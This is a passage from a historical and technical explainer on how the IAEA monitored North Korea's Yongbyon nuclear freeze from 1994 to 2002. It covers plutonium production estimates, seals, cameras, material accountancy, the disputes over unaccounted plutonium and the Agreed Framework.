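# Monitoring North Korea's Yongbyon freeze, 1994 to 2002

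## Yongbyon's plants and how seals and cameras verify a shutdown

Yongbyon is a nuclear research centre about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, where North Korea made the plutonium for its first nuclear test. From 1994 to the end of 2002 its plutonium plants stood idle under the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea promised the United States it would shut them down in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, monitored this "freeze" with seals, cameras and inspectors who were always on site. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) lists five frozen facilities: a fuel rod fabrication plant, a small working reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium, and two larger, unfinished reactors. The freeze ended in December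 2002, when North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

### From uranium to plutonium

Only traces of plutonium occur in nature, so a country that wants it has to make it in a reactor. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb.

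Plutonium production at Yongbyon began in the fabrication plant, which turned natural uranium into metal fuel rods. Operators loaded the rods into the 5 MWe reactor, which started up in 1986. The reactor uses graphite to slow neutrons and gas to carry away heat. This design runs on natural uranium, so North Korea did not need an enrichment plant to fuel it. In *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), David Albright, a physicist at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, considered this type of reactor ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium.

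Producing weapons-grade plutonium also depends on taking the fuel out early. The longer a rod stays in the core, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier isotopes that bomb designers don't want. According to *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure*, North Korean officials have said that they usually discharge fuel after drawing 600 to 700 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne and refuel the core every two to three years.

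Spent rods are hot and intensely radioactive when they leave the reactor, so they go into a pond beside it, where water cools them and shields the staff. More than 8,000 rods were in that pond when the freeze ended. The last stage was the Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea's name for its reprocessing plant. A reprocessing plant dissolves the rods and chemically separates the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the waste. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, toured the building in May 1992 and reported that it was about 80 per cent complete, with some 40 per cent of the equipment in place. According to Albright, Blix had no doubt that the finished plant would count as a reprocessing plant in the agency's terms.

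North Korea makes no new plutonium while the reactor is off. Shutting down the laboratory as well prevents the country from extracting the plutonium already in the spent rods, but the rods remain a short distance away.

The two unfinished reactors used the same gas-graphite design on a much larger scale. One was a 50 MWe reactor at Yongbyon, and the other was a 200 MWe reactor at Taechon, elsewhere in North Pyongan Province. *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*, published in 2006 by the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, estimated that the 50 MWe reactor would raise plutonium output tenfold.

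### How much plutonium the reactors could make

The reactors are named for their electrical output in megawatts (MWe), but plutonium production depends on their heat output, which is typically three to five times greater. The Institute for Science and International Security (2014) puts the small reactor's nominal heat output at up to 25 megawatts, with actual power somewhat lower. North Korea started calling it a 5 MWe reactor in the early 1990s, when it was denying that the plutonium was for weapons.

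A common rule of thumb for reactors of this type is 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat:

plutonium (grams) ≈ 0.9 × heat output (megawatts) × days at that output

Splitting about one gram of uranium releases one megawatt-day of heat. Each split nucleus also frees enough spare neutrons to convert a little less than one atom of uranium-238 into plutonium, so the fuel gains a little less than one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. This ratio holds only for lightly irradiated fuel. In rods that stay in the core longer, some of the new plutonium itself splits, and the yield per megawatt-day falls.

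The small reactor makes 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Running at 20 megawatts for 300 days a year, it makes 0.9 × 20 × 300 = 5,400 grams, or 5.4 kg. That fits the estimate in *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) of up to 6 kg a year.

The rule also works for the larger reactors. Albright estimated the heat output of the larger Yongbyon reactor at 200 megawatts and that of the Taechon reactor at 600 to 800. With outputs of 25, 200 and 800 megawatts, and all three reactors running 85 per cent of the time, the rule gives about 286 kg of plutonium a year. The Nautilus Institute's *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea* gives 280 kg on the same assumption, and 210 kg if the two bigger reactors run only 60 per cent of the time (the rule gives 204). The figures are close enough to suggest that both calculations use much the same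 rule, so the match is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence. On either estimate, most of the production that the freeze prevented would have come from the two larger reactors, which had not yet been built.

The IAEA measures such amounts against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in processing and manufacture. At 5.4 kg a year, the small reactor would need about 18 months to make that much.

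A capable weapons programme may need less plutonium for a bomb than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg. Albright estimated that the fuel North Korea unloaded in 1994 held 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8, and that this was enough for four or five weapons, which works out at 5 or 6 kg each. The same fuel holds only about three significant quantities. The 8 kg figure is therefore best read as a planning figure for inspections rather than the minimum needed for a bomb.

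### Counting the material

The IAEA's basic method is material accountancy, which works much like a stock audit. The operator declares what it holds, and inspectors count the items, measure some of them and compare the results with the records. For any defined area of a plant, over any period, the books should satisfy an equation that the IAEA (2022) sets out in its Safeguards Glossary:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

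Inspectors can count fuel rods individually, so the number in a reactor or spent-fuel pond should match the records exactly. Any difference means a bookkeeping mistake or a missing rod.

The Yongbyon rods were easy to audit in one respect: each held very little plutonium. Spread Albright's 25 kg over 8,000 rods and each contains about 3 grams, so a thief would have to remove some 2,600 rods, nearly a third of the pond, to collect a significant quantity. The glossary also has a formula for how many items inspectors must check at random to catch such a theft:

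n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D the number of items the thief would have to take or falsify. With N = 8,000, D = 2,560 and β = 0.1, n is 8. Checking eight rods would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap or dummy, if inspectors could reach any rod and tell a real one from a fake. They can often identify spent fuel in water by eye, using a viewer that picks up the faint blue glow of irradiated fuel. A missing glow can expose a dummy, but the viewer can't measure how much plutonium a rod contains.

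Reprocessing makes the audit much harder because inspectors can't count the rods once they dissolve. They have to work out the plutonium content from volumes, concentrations and samples. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in a reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts. For the small reactor's output, that is about 50 grams a year, which hardly matters. For 280 kg a year, it is 2.8 kg, and the usual 95 per cent margin of two standard deviations is 5.6 kg either way. The accounts could be wrong by most of a significant quantity every year, and no one could tell whether the cause was theft or measurement error.

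### Seals

Measuring everything again at each visit would be slow and expensive, so the IAEA also uses containment and surveillance, meaning barriers, seals and cameras that show whether anything has moved since the last check. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or used a crane, door or valve, so inspectors can verify that a machine is idle as well as that material is in place.

The standard device is a coin-sized metal cap seal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a multistrand wire runs through the seal's metal base, and a double copper cap snaps onto the base to close the loop. Before an inspector fits the seal, the IAEA records the inside of the cap, where random scratches and smears of solder form a unique pattern. An inspector later detaches the seal, which can be used only once, and takes it back to Vienna, where staff compare the pattern with the original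 image. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) reports that staff examine about 20,000 cap seals this way each year.

Under this procedure, an inspector on site can see that a seal is missing or that someone has cut its wire, but a careful forgery would be detected only when the seal reached headquarters. The agency also has fibre-optic seals, called COBRA seals, that inspectors can check on the spot by photographing the pattern of the fibre ends and comparing it with the previous picture. They are much less common, with about 1,000 in the field according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*.

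A seal's only function is to make sure that opening it leaves a trace. It can't keep anyone out, since wire cutters will open it in a second. Inspectors have to check the whole enclosure as well as the seal, because someone could leave the seal intact and tamper with the wire, or cut through the back of the container and weld it shut again.

### Cameras

The surveillance cameras the IAEA uses take still pictures at intervals. The agency sets the interval well below the shortest time someone would need to remove the material, so that any movement appears in at least two frames and the reviewer can tell which way the object was going. For instance, if moving a shielded flask across a hall took at least 20 minutes, a picture every 10 minutes would show it twice.

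On that schedule, one camera takes 144 pictures a day, or about 13,000 in three months, which inspectors have to review afterwards. Early systems used film, and later ones used videotape and then digital storage. Review software can now pick out frames that show a change in a chosen area. The IAEA considers cameras most effective in storage areas such as spent fuel ponds, where few legitimate activities look like the removal of material. In a busy hall, a reviewer has to decide whether each of hundreds of movements was legitimate.

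### What a broken seal or missing picture proves

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, the one closest in time to the freeze, sorts the results of these devices into three classes. A result is "acceptable" if the device worked, its data agree with the operator's declarations and nobody has tampered with it. A broken seal or a lighting failure can make the result "not acceptable", and the agency must then follow up. A result may be merely "inconclusive" if the operator was doing normal work it had announced in advance.

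None of these classes means that anything was stolen, since seals break by accident and in emergencies, and power cuts darken halls. A broken seal is evidence that someone could have reached the contents. Inspectors have to count or measure the contents again to determine whether anyone did.

A gap in the pictures is treated the same way, except that its length matters. If the camera missed five minutes and removing a flask takes twenty, the frames on either side should still show any attempt. After a gap of several days, inspectors can't rule out a removal. For material that is hard to remeasure, the agency prefers to cover each possible removal route with two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that one failure doesn't force a new measurement.

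An intact seal is strong evidence that nobody has opened the enclosure it secures, but it provides no evidence about activity in other buildings, even nearby ones.

### Continuity of knowledge and the advantage of a stopped plant

All these devices protect continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier verification without repeating it. If they counted the rods in March, and the seals and pictures are in order in June, the March count still stands. If the record breaks, they have to measure again. This is why, after the seals came off in December 2002, the IAEA asked North Korea for new measurements of the nuclear material as well as new seals and cameras.

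Seals and cameras preserve what inspectors knew at the start but do not fill gaps in that knowledge. The agency sometimes seals material that nobody has yet measured, to keep it unchanged until someone can, and its glossary calls this a "freeze". Years later, intact seals on a container of such material would show that the contents had not changed, but not what they were.

Seals and cameras are well suited to monitoring a stopped plant. Nobody needs to open the reactor, run the refuelling machine or move rods through the pond, so the seals can stay shut for months and the cameras should record almost no movement. Any use of the equipment is therefore suspicious, and inspectors can notice it without measuring plutonium. The operator also has few innocent explanations apart from maintenance, which it can announce beforehand.

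Most of that advantage disappears when the plant restarts. Operators have to break seals for ordinary work, cameras record a lot of legitimate movement, and the stock changes between inspections. The agency then needs other instruments, such as monitors that track a reactor's power or gauges that measure the volume and density of solutions in a reprocessing plant's tanks. It also needs inspectors on site at critical moments. When North Korea announced in December 2002 that it would restart, the IAEA's director general replied that inspectors would have to be present while operators loaded the 5 MWe reactor and while the reprocessing plant ran.

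### How quickly inspectors must notice

Detection is useful only if it happens before the state can build a bomb. The IAEA therefore estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal bomb parts, and sets a target time for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity. The estimates assume the worst case, in which the necessary factories already exist, the state has tested its processes, and the weapon's other components are ready. The 2001 glossary gave the following figures.

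| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Separated plutonium as pure oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural uranium, including fresh fuel | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals mainly determine how often inspectors visit. They leave little or no margin, because the detection goal in every row is at least as long as the longest conversion time. On the agency's own assumptions, a state that diverted separated plutonium the day after an inspection could have the metal parts ready before the next one.

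Nearly all the known plutonium at Yongbyon was in the spent rods, with only a small amount of separated oxide at the Radiochemical Laboratory, so the three-month detection goal mattered most. Inspectors living at the site could detect tampering much sooner. When North Korea began cutting seals at the reactor, the inspectors told the director general in Vienna on 21 December 2002, before anyone had touched the seals on the pond.

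## 1992 to June 1994: the plutonium the inspectors could not account for

When the freeze began, the IAEA had spent two years trying to establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated before inspectors arrived. North Korea had declared about 90 grams, but the agency's measurements suggested more, possibly several kilograms. North Korea blocked a search for hidden waste and measurements of fuel rods from known positions in the reactor, the two checks most likely to settle the amount.

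### The declaration of May 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in December 1985. The treaty also required it to let the IAEA verify all its nuclear material, but the safeguards agreement that put this into practice took effect only on 10 April 1992. By then the 5 MWe reactor had been running for about six years without inspection. On 4 May North Korea submitted its initial declaration of nuclear material, the baseline for all later accounting.

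Inspectors had to decide whether the declaration was correct and complete. Correctness was easier to check, because they could count and measure the listed material. To judge completeness, they had to look for signs of unlisted material.

North Korea declared a single reprocessing campaign, in the spring of 1990, using damaged rods from the 5 MWe reactor. According to Albright, the rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the operators recovered 90 and lost 40 in waste and equipment. The arms control analyst Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, gives lower figures of 62 grams recovered from about 90, in 86 broken rods. Both accounts imply a recovery rate of 69 per cent, and the recovered plutonium in each is about 1 per cent of a significant quantity.

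North Korean officials also told Blix that their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in 1975 from fuel irradiated in the IRT, a small Soviet-supplied research reactor. They said they had gone from that experiment to the 180-metre-long Radiochemical Laboratory without building a pilot plant first. Western officials thought this possible, though some suspected that there was an undiscovered pilot plant.

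### Reading a date from americium

Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled freshly purified plutonium. The IAEA had begun using particle analysis on such wipes in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The method works on a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram), so it can yield a result even in a plant that looks clean.

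The traces can show when someone last purified the plutonium. A small part of reactor plutonium, less than 0.5 per cent in this case, is plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so purified plutonium starts with almost none and then slowly accumulates it:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ e^(λt) − 1

Here t is the time in years since purification, and λ is ln 2 ÷ 14.3, or about 0.0485 per year. The formula leaves out the decay of the americium, whose half-life is more than 400 years. The ratio is about 0.050 after one year, 0.102 after two and 0.157 after three. For a sample analysed in mid-1992, those ratios would date purification to mid-1991, mid-1990 and mid-1989.

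The IAEA's samples gave dates in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had run only one reprocessing campaign, they should all have given roughly the same date. Accidental mixing is a poor explanation for the spread, because a mixture of old and new plutonium gives a date between the two, which makes separate campaigns harder to tell apart.

Albright's account of the method uses a half-life of 13.2 years, which would make a two-year-old sample look about two months younger. That shift is too small to merge the three dates.

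A more serious objection was that the operators had washed the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed one element more readily than the other and so distorted the ratio. The IAEA therefore also took samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and according to Albright these samples showed the same type of inconsistency. He still did not consider the dates beyond dispute.

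### Waste that did not match the product

The isotopes of plutonium provided a separate test. The share of plutonium-240 rises the longer fuel rods are irradiated, and chemical separation doesn't change it. The plutonium product and the traces left in the waste should therefore contain the same share if both came from the same rods.

The share of plutonium-240 in several waste samples and in the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared product, which meant that North Korea had processed other fuel. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the product and the waste to two gloves that don't make a pair. There should be more plutonium somewhere that matches the known waste, and more waste that matches the known plutonium.

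The isotopes also suggested that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea had declared. If Lewis's figures are what North Korea reported, it declared 90 grams of plutonium in 86 rods. At 6.2 kg of uranium per rod, that is about 170 grams per tonne, or about 190 megawatt-days per tonne at 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Albright estimated 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, based on the plutonium the IAEA had sampled.

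None of these tests could show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because isotope ratios are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Inspectors considered two possibilities. North Korea might have reprocessed more IRT fuel than it admitted, which would add a few tens of grams at most, or it might have removed more rods from the 5 MWe reactor, which could add several kilograms.

North Korea called the inconsistencies a fabrication, and offered explanations for them in an aide-memoire that its UN ambassador circulated in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1995). It said the odd isotopes in the waste came from the 1975 experiment, because scientists had poured the leftover solution into the waste tank. It also accused the IAEA of using an average irradiation figure instead of calculating one for the particular rods that broke.

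Both explanations are physically possible. Solution from another reactor's fuel would change the isotopes in a tank, and irradiation did vary several-fold across the core. But old solution in a waste tank doesn't explain the mismatched plutonium in the glove boxes at the end of the process, and neither explanation fits the americium dates. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials were ready to accept part of North Korea's account, but not as an explanation for the glove boxes. Operating records might have helped, but North Korea provided few.

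### The waste sites and the special inspection

Inspectors had good reason to look for hidden waste, because it is much bulkier than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, Blix told the Security Council, but reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for every kilogram. At that rate, the declared 90 grams would leave 18 cubic metres, and 10 kg would leave 2,000. The size of a large undeclared waste store would therefore help inspectors estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated, which they could not do from the isotope ratios.

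In the autumn of 1992 the IAEA received American satellite photographs of two suspicious sites at Yongbyon. One was a building 50 metres long, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys, but later ones showed only one because banked earth hid the lower floor. Two trenches between the building and the laboratory looked like the start of a pipeline.

The other site was an outdoor store with round and square holes in a concrete structure, a layout typical of waste sites at Soviet-supplied research reactors. North Korea had since buried it, erased the road and planted trees and shrubs over it. This store probably served the IRT, so waste from it would have helped test the theory that only grams were missing. Tanks under the building near the laboratory would have been much stronger evidence that kilograms were missing.

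Two IAEA officials had already been inside the building on 14 September 1992, after North Korea invited the agency to see any site it liked, declared or not. They found a single storey with some military equipment. They had no instruments that could detect a basement, and the photographs reached the agency only later. When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying that both places were military sites and that the request relied on a third country's intelligence.

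Blix then formally requested a "special inspection" on 9 February 1993. The safeguards agreement lets the IAEA seek such access, beyond its routine visits, when its information is inadequate. His request was the first for an undeclared site anywhere. On 25 February the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, decided that access was "essential and urgent".

North Korea responded on 12 March by announcing that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its statement, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it accused the agency of spying for Washington and predicted that opening one military site would lead to a demand to open another. It also complained about Team Spirit, a large military exercise that the United States and South Korea had just resumed.

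North Korea had some reason to fear setting a precedent, since it had never signed a peace treaty with its main adversaries. But the IAEA had offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, and North Korea did not accept the offer. The refusal was still weak evidence of how much plutonium was missing, because a government hiding a few grams' worth of old waste might also have refused.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had denied access, and referred the case to the Security Council. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that any had.

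Leaving the treaty takes three months' notice. On 11 June, after talks with the United States and just before the notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. It then claimed a "unique status" under which it owed the IAEA only "continuity of safeguards", meaning little more than upkeep of the agency's seals and cameras. The IAEA maintained that the whole agreement still applied, but in practice North Korea decided what inspectors could do. Before a visit in August 1993, it offered to let them do no more than replace tapes and batteries, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

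When inspectors next returned, in March 1994, they found broken seals, gaps in the camera record and a second process line close to completion at the Radiochemical Laboratory. They had lost continuity of knowledge for the period since February 1993. They took new samples and measured gamma radiation at selected points in the plant, and the early results showed no sign that anyone had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel. The main uncertainty was still what had happened before 1992.

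### Estimates of the missing plutonium

The kilogram estimates all depend on a shutdown of the 5 MWe reactor in 1989. The American defence secretary, Les Aspin, said in December 1993 that it had lasted 100 days. Another official later told Albright that it was closer to 70. The question was whether North Korea had used the time to replace the original fuel core.

Albright first worked out how much fuel North Korea could have moved. He assumed that its refuelling machines worked as fast as those at Calder Hall, a British power station of similar design. One machine would then remove about 0.75 tonnes a day and need 65 days to empty the core, and perhaps half that time to refill it. In 70 days, one machine could have replaced half to two-thirds of the fuel, and two might have replaced all of it. He settled on a range of 25 to 50 tonnes.

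He then estimated how much plutonium that fuel contained. The plutonium in the IAEA's samples was 2.25 to 2.5 per cent plutonium-240, which corresponds to the 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne mentioned above and to 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel. The discharged fuel would therefore have held 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, and North Korea would have had 6 to 13 kg after losing a tenth in reprocessing.

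| Estimate | Plutonium separated | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | 62 or 90 grams, depending on the source | One campaign, damaged rods only |
| IAEA's low scenario | At most a few tens of grams more | The extra fuel came from the IRT |
| Albright, half the core | About 6 kg | One refuelling machine in 1989 |
| Albright, the whole core | About 13 kg | Two machines, and all the fuel as heavily irradiated as the samples |
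| American intelligence, as reported by Lewis | 8–9 kg | North Korea secretly unloaded the reactor in 1989 |

The 13 kg figure is the hardest to defend. To make that much plutonium by 1989, the reactor would have had to run at the equivalent of full power 55 per cent of the time, and an American official told Albright that it ran badly for its first year and a half. The same article gives a lower average irradiation of the whole core, 200 megawatt-days per tonne, which Albright considered consistent with what was known of the reactor's early years. At that level, the core would have contained about 10 kg of plutonium, or 9 kg after losses, which is close to the American estimate.

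The number of machines also suggests a lower figure. An IAEA official said that a second machine reached the reactor only a few weeks before the 1994 unloading. If so, North Korea had only one machine in 1989 and probably could not have replaced the whole core in 70 days. If there was a secret unloading, it more likely yielded 6 to 9 kg of plutonium than 13 kg.

It is not certain that North Korea had a hidden stock of plutonium at all. The reactor was shut down for 70 days in 1989, but a new reactor with start-up problems and damaged fuel could easily be out of service that long. American intelligence agencies judged that North Korea had enough plutonium for "one, possibly two" weapons, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. More than a decade later, North Korea handed over thousands of pages of operating records. Albright found them consistent with North Korea's own account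 and thought they would be extremely difficult to forge. Lewis, writing after their release, still listed the sampling discrepancies, the 1989 shutdown and the camouflaged waste site as reasons for suspicion, and thought the truth might never come out.

### The unloading of May and June 1994

In early 1994 the best evidence of whether North Korea had replaced the reactor's core in 1989 was the fuel still inside it. North Korea said this was the original core, loaded in 1986, apart from the damaged rods it had removed. If so, it could not have separated kilograms of plutonium from that reactor's fuel, but the declaration was false if most of the rods dated only from 1989.

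To find out, the IAEA wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from specific positions as North Korea unloaded the reactor, keep them apart under seal and measure them later. It had told North Korea in February 1993 what it would need.

A rod's position mattered because the core did not irradiate its fuel evenly. About 7,700 rods (usually rounded to 8,000) stood in 812 vertical channels, stacked up to ten high, and a rod near the centre received several times as much irradiation as one at the edge. Inspectors could therefore learn little from measuring a rod about how long it had been in the reactor unless they knew where in the core it had been.

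Suppose that after eight years the burnup of the original rods ranged from 300 megawatt-days per tonne at the edge to 900 at the centre. A fresh rod placed in the centre halfway through would have reached about 450. Inspectors who knew it came from the centre could tell from that reading that it was a replacement. But if they found it in the pond with no record of its position, it would look like an original rod from between the centre and the edge.

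On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already started unloading fuel. It had earlier said the job would take two months, but it was using a new, faster machine and, according to an IAEA official, working around the clock. By 27 May almost half the fuel was out.

IAEA officials were in Pyongyang from 25 to 27 May to negotiate. North Korea would not let them select rods because it classed this as an inspection activity, which its "unique status" ruled out. The IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) sets out the method North Korea offered instead. The operators were putting 40 rods from four channels into each basket and recording which channels the rods came from and where each basket stood in the pond. Under this method, someone could later measure the gamma radiation at both ends of every rod and compare it with calculated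 neutron levels along the channels to work out where each rod had been.

The IAEA rejected this method. According to a North Korean protest, *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1994), the agency objected that the method relied on operators' records that nobody could verify, and that it would not be possible to reconstruct the layout of the core. North Korea replied that IAEA inspectors were confirming the records every day.

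Daily checks by inspectors would have helped, but the inspectors arrived after the unloading had begun. The method was also partly circular, because it inferred a rod's position from its irradiation, whereas the IAEA wanted to start from a known position and test whether the irradiation fitted the declared history. Within a basket, the method could assign a replacement rod with too little irradiation to a position where a low reading was normal.

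On 30 May the Security Council urged North Korea to unload the fuel in a way that met the IAEA's requirements. The agency proposed three other arrangements, which it considered free of technical or safety problems. North Korea rejected them on 2 June as the same demand in another form. That day Blix reported that the agency had lost the chance to select the rods. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes this loss as irreversible. By mid-June nearly all the fuel was in the pond.

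Inspectors were reasonably confident that nobody had diverted any of the discharged fuel, and they could keep it under seals and cameras. But they could no longer tell where in the core each rod had been, so they had lost the most direct test of whether this was the first core. The IAEA spent later years looking for other ways to reconstruct the reactor's history.

The unloading also set off a political crisis. The United States broke off talks on 3 June and began seeking UN sanctions. On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended non-medical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. Three days later North Korea quit the agency, although its safeguards agreement remained in force. Former president Jimmy Carter, who feared that sanctions would make war more likely, then travelled to North Korea to meet its leader, Kim Il Sung.

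On 22 June President Clinton announced that North Korea would not refuel the reactor or reprocess the discharged rods while talks continued, and that inspectors could stay at Yongbyon to check. North Korea did not agree to let them investigate whether it had diverted plutonium in the past. The American government had decided that investigation could wait. Three of the officials involved recalled, in a memoir that Lewis quotes, that Clinton and his advisers thought it more urgent to stop North Korea getting more plutonium than to establish how much it already had. The rods in the pond now held about 25 kg of plutonium, at least twice as much as most estimates of what North Korea might have separated before.

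## October and November 1994: what the IAEA was asked to verify

The halt that Clinton announced in June 1994 was meant to last only while talks continued. American and North Korean negotiators met in Geneva on 8 July, broke off after Kim Il Sung died, and resumed in August. On 21 October, Robert Gallucci for the United States and Kang Sok Ju for North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. It turned the halt into a longer freeze that the IAEA would monitor, but North Korea would not have to account for its past plutonium until much of a new reactor had been built.

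### What each side promised

In the *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), which the IAEA circulated to its members, North Korea agreed to freeze its "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" within a month and to dismantle them later. The United States agreed to arrange for light-water reactors totalling about 2,000 MWe by a target date of 2003. It would also arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year, until the first reactor was complete.

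Light-water reactors use ordinary water to slow neutrons and run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have to import. In *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing for Congress, Niksch (2001) reports that American officials expected this dependence on imports to give them leverage if North Korea broke the agreement.

The oil was compensation for the energy North Korea gave up by stopping its own reactors. A tonne of heavy fuel oil holds about 40 gigajoules, so 500,000 tonnes would produce about 220 megawatts of electricity for a year in a power station with 35 per cent efficiency. The three graphite reactors had a combined planned output of 255 megawatts, or about 217 if they ran 85 per cent of the time. The oil therefore roughly matched the output of all three, although only the smallest was working. Niksch mentions reports that satellite photographs showed no power lines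 at the reactors.

Each side held back its most valuable concession until the other had acted. The last three stages below are based partly on the State Department's interpretation, as Niksch describes it, because the public text does not mention sending the spent rods abroad.

| Stage | United States and partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | – | Freeze the plants and admit IAEA monitors |
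| Within three months | Begin oil deliveries, ease trade barriers | Ease trade barriers |
| Reactor supply contract signed | Commit to building the reactors | Accept ordinary inspections again at plants outside the freeze |
| "Significant portion" of the project complete | Finish the non-nuclear buildings of the first reactor | Comply fully with safeguards |
| Key nuclear components arrive | Deliver the components | Start shipping out the spent rods |
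| First reactor complete | End oil deliveries | Ship out the last rods, start dismantling |
| Second reactor complete | – | Finish dismantling |

The United States, Japan and South Korea founded KEDO on 9 March 1995 to pay for and supply the reactors and the oil. Its founding agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1995), specifies two reactors of a South Korean model, each of about 1,000 MWe. North Korea at first refused to deal with KEDO or South Korea, but signed a supply agreement with KEDO on 15 December 1995. KEDO had no part in inspecting the frozen plants, but its building schedule determined when the IAEA could investigate North Korea's past nuclear activities.

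The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *Implications of the U.S./North Korean Agreement on Nuclear Issues* (1996) that the Agreed Framework was a political agreement with no legal force. State Department lawyers wrote that the two sides "decided" on the steps because "agreed" would have suggested a binding treaty, and they wanted to stay free to respond to North Korea's behaviour. To reassure North Korea, Clinton promised in his *Letter of Assurances* (1994) to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. The later supply agreement was legally binding.

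### The confidential minute

The public text was four pages long. Riding (1994) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. and North Korea Sign Pact to End Nuclear Dispute* that the two sides had also signed a confidential document. Gallucci described it as more specific than the public text and consistent with it. According to Niksch, American officials reportedly said that this "confidential minute" prohibited North Korea from building new nuclear facilities elsewhere in the country. As of early 2001, North Korea had not acknowledged that the minute existed, so the accounts of its contents come only from the American side.

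If the American account is right, the minute closed a gap in the public text, which froze graphite reactors and "related facilities" but did not mention uranium enrichment. It did commit North Korea to take steps to implement its 1991 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries renounced enrichment and reprocessing plants. But the Agreed Framework assigned nobody to search the country for a hidden plant. Gallucci told Congress that the IAEA could still request a special inspection if it discovered new nuclear activity. The agency would first have needed evidence of where to look, and North Korea had refused one such request in 1993.

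### The clause that put off the past

North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement once a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before "key nuclear components" arrived. Full compliance included "all steps that may be deemed necessary by the IAEA" to verify North Korea's 1992 initial declaration.

GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998) explains that the supply agreement defined both terms. A "significant portion" meant the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings. The key components were items that nuclear exporting countries had agreed to control, including the system that produces steam from the reactor's heat. North Korea would therefore have a power station's buildings, but not the equipment needed to run it, when it had to account for its past nuclear activities.

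The clause set no date, because the American negotiators did not want to commit to a delivery schedule. Officials in Washington guessed that verification would begin in about 1999, but construction took much longer to start. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, KEDO's builders poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002, and the first key components were then scheduled for mid-2005. KEDO ended the project in May 2006, so North Korea never reached the stage where it had to comply.

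Even without delays, the two sides would probably have clashed over the timing. In 2000 the IAEA estimated it would need three to four years to verify the declaration. To finish by mid-2005, it would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002. North Korea had told the agency in 1996 that the work could not begin until the significant portion was complete. Under North Korea's interpretation, KEDO would have had to finish the shell and then wait years before installing the reactor.

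The clause also did not mention special inspections. Gallucci maintained that "all steps" included them, and that North Korea would have to open the two suspected waste sites if the IAEA still wanted to see them. North Korea's descriptions of its obligations did not include special inspections.

This did not delay the freeze, because inspectors could confirm that a plant was idle, and seal it, without knowing how much plutonium it had produced. They visited the five facilities from 23 to 28 November 1994 and found the three working plants shut down and construction stopped at the two unfinished reactors. To check the declaration, they would have had to measure the spent fuel, analyse waste and examine operating records, and North Korea could postpone all of that until KEDO had finished the buildings.

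### The IAEA's mandate

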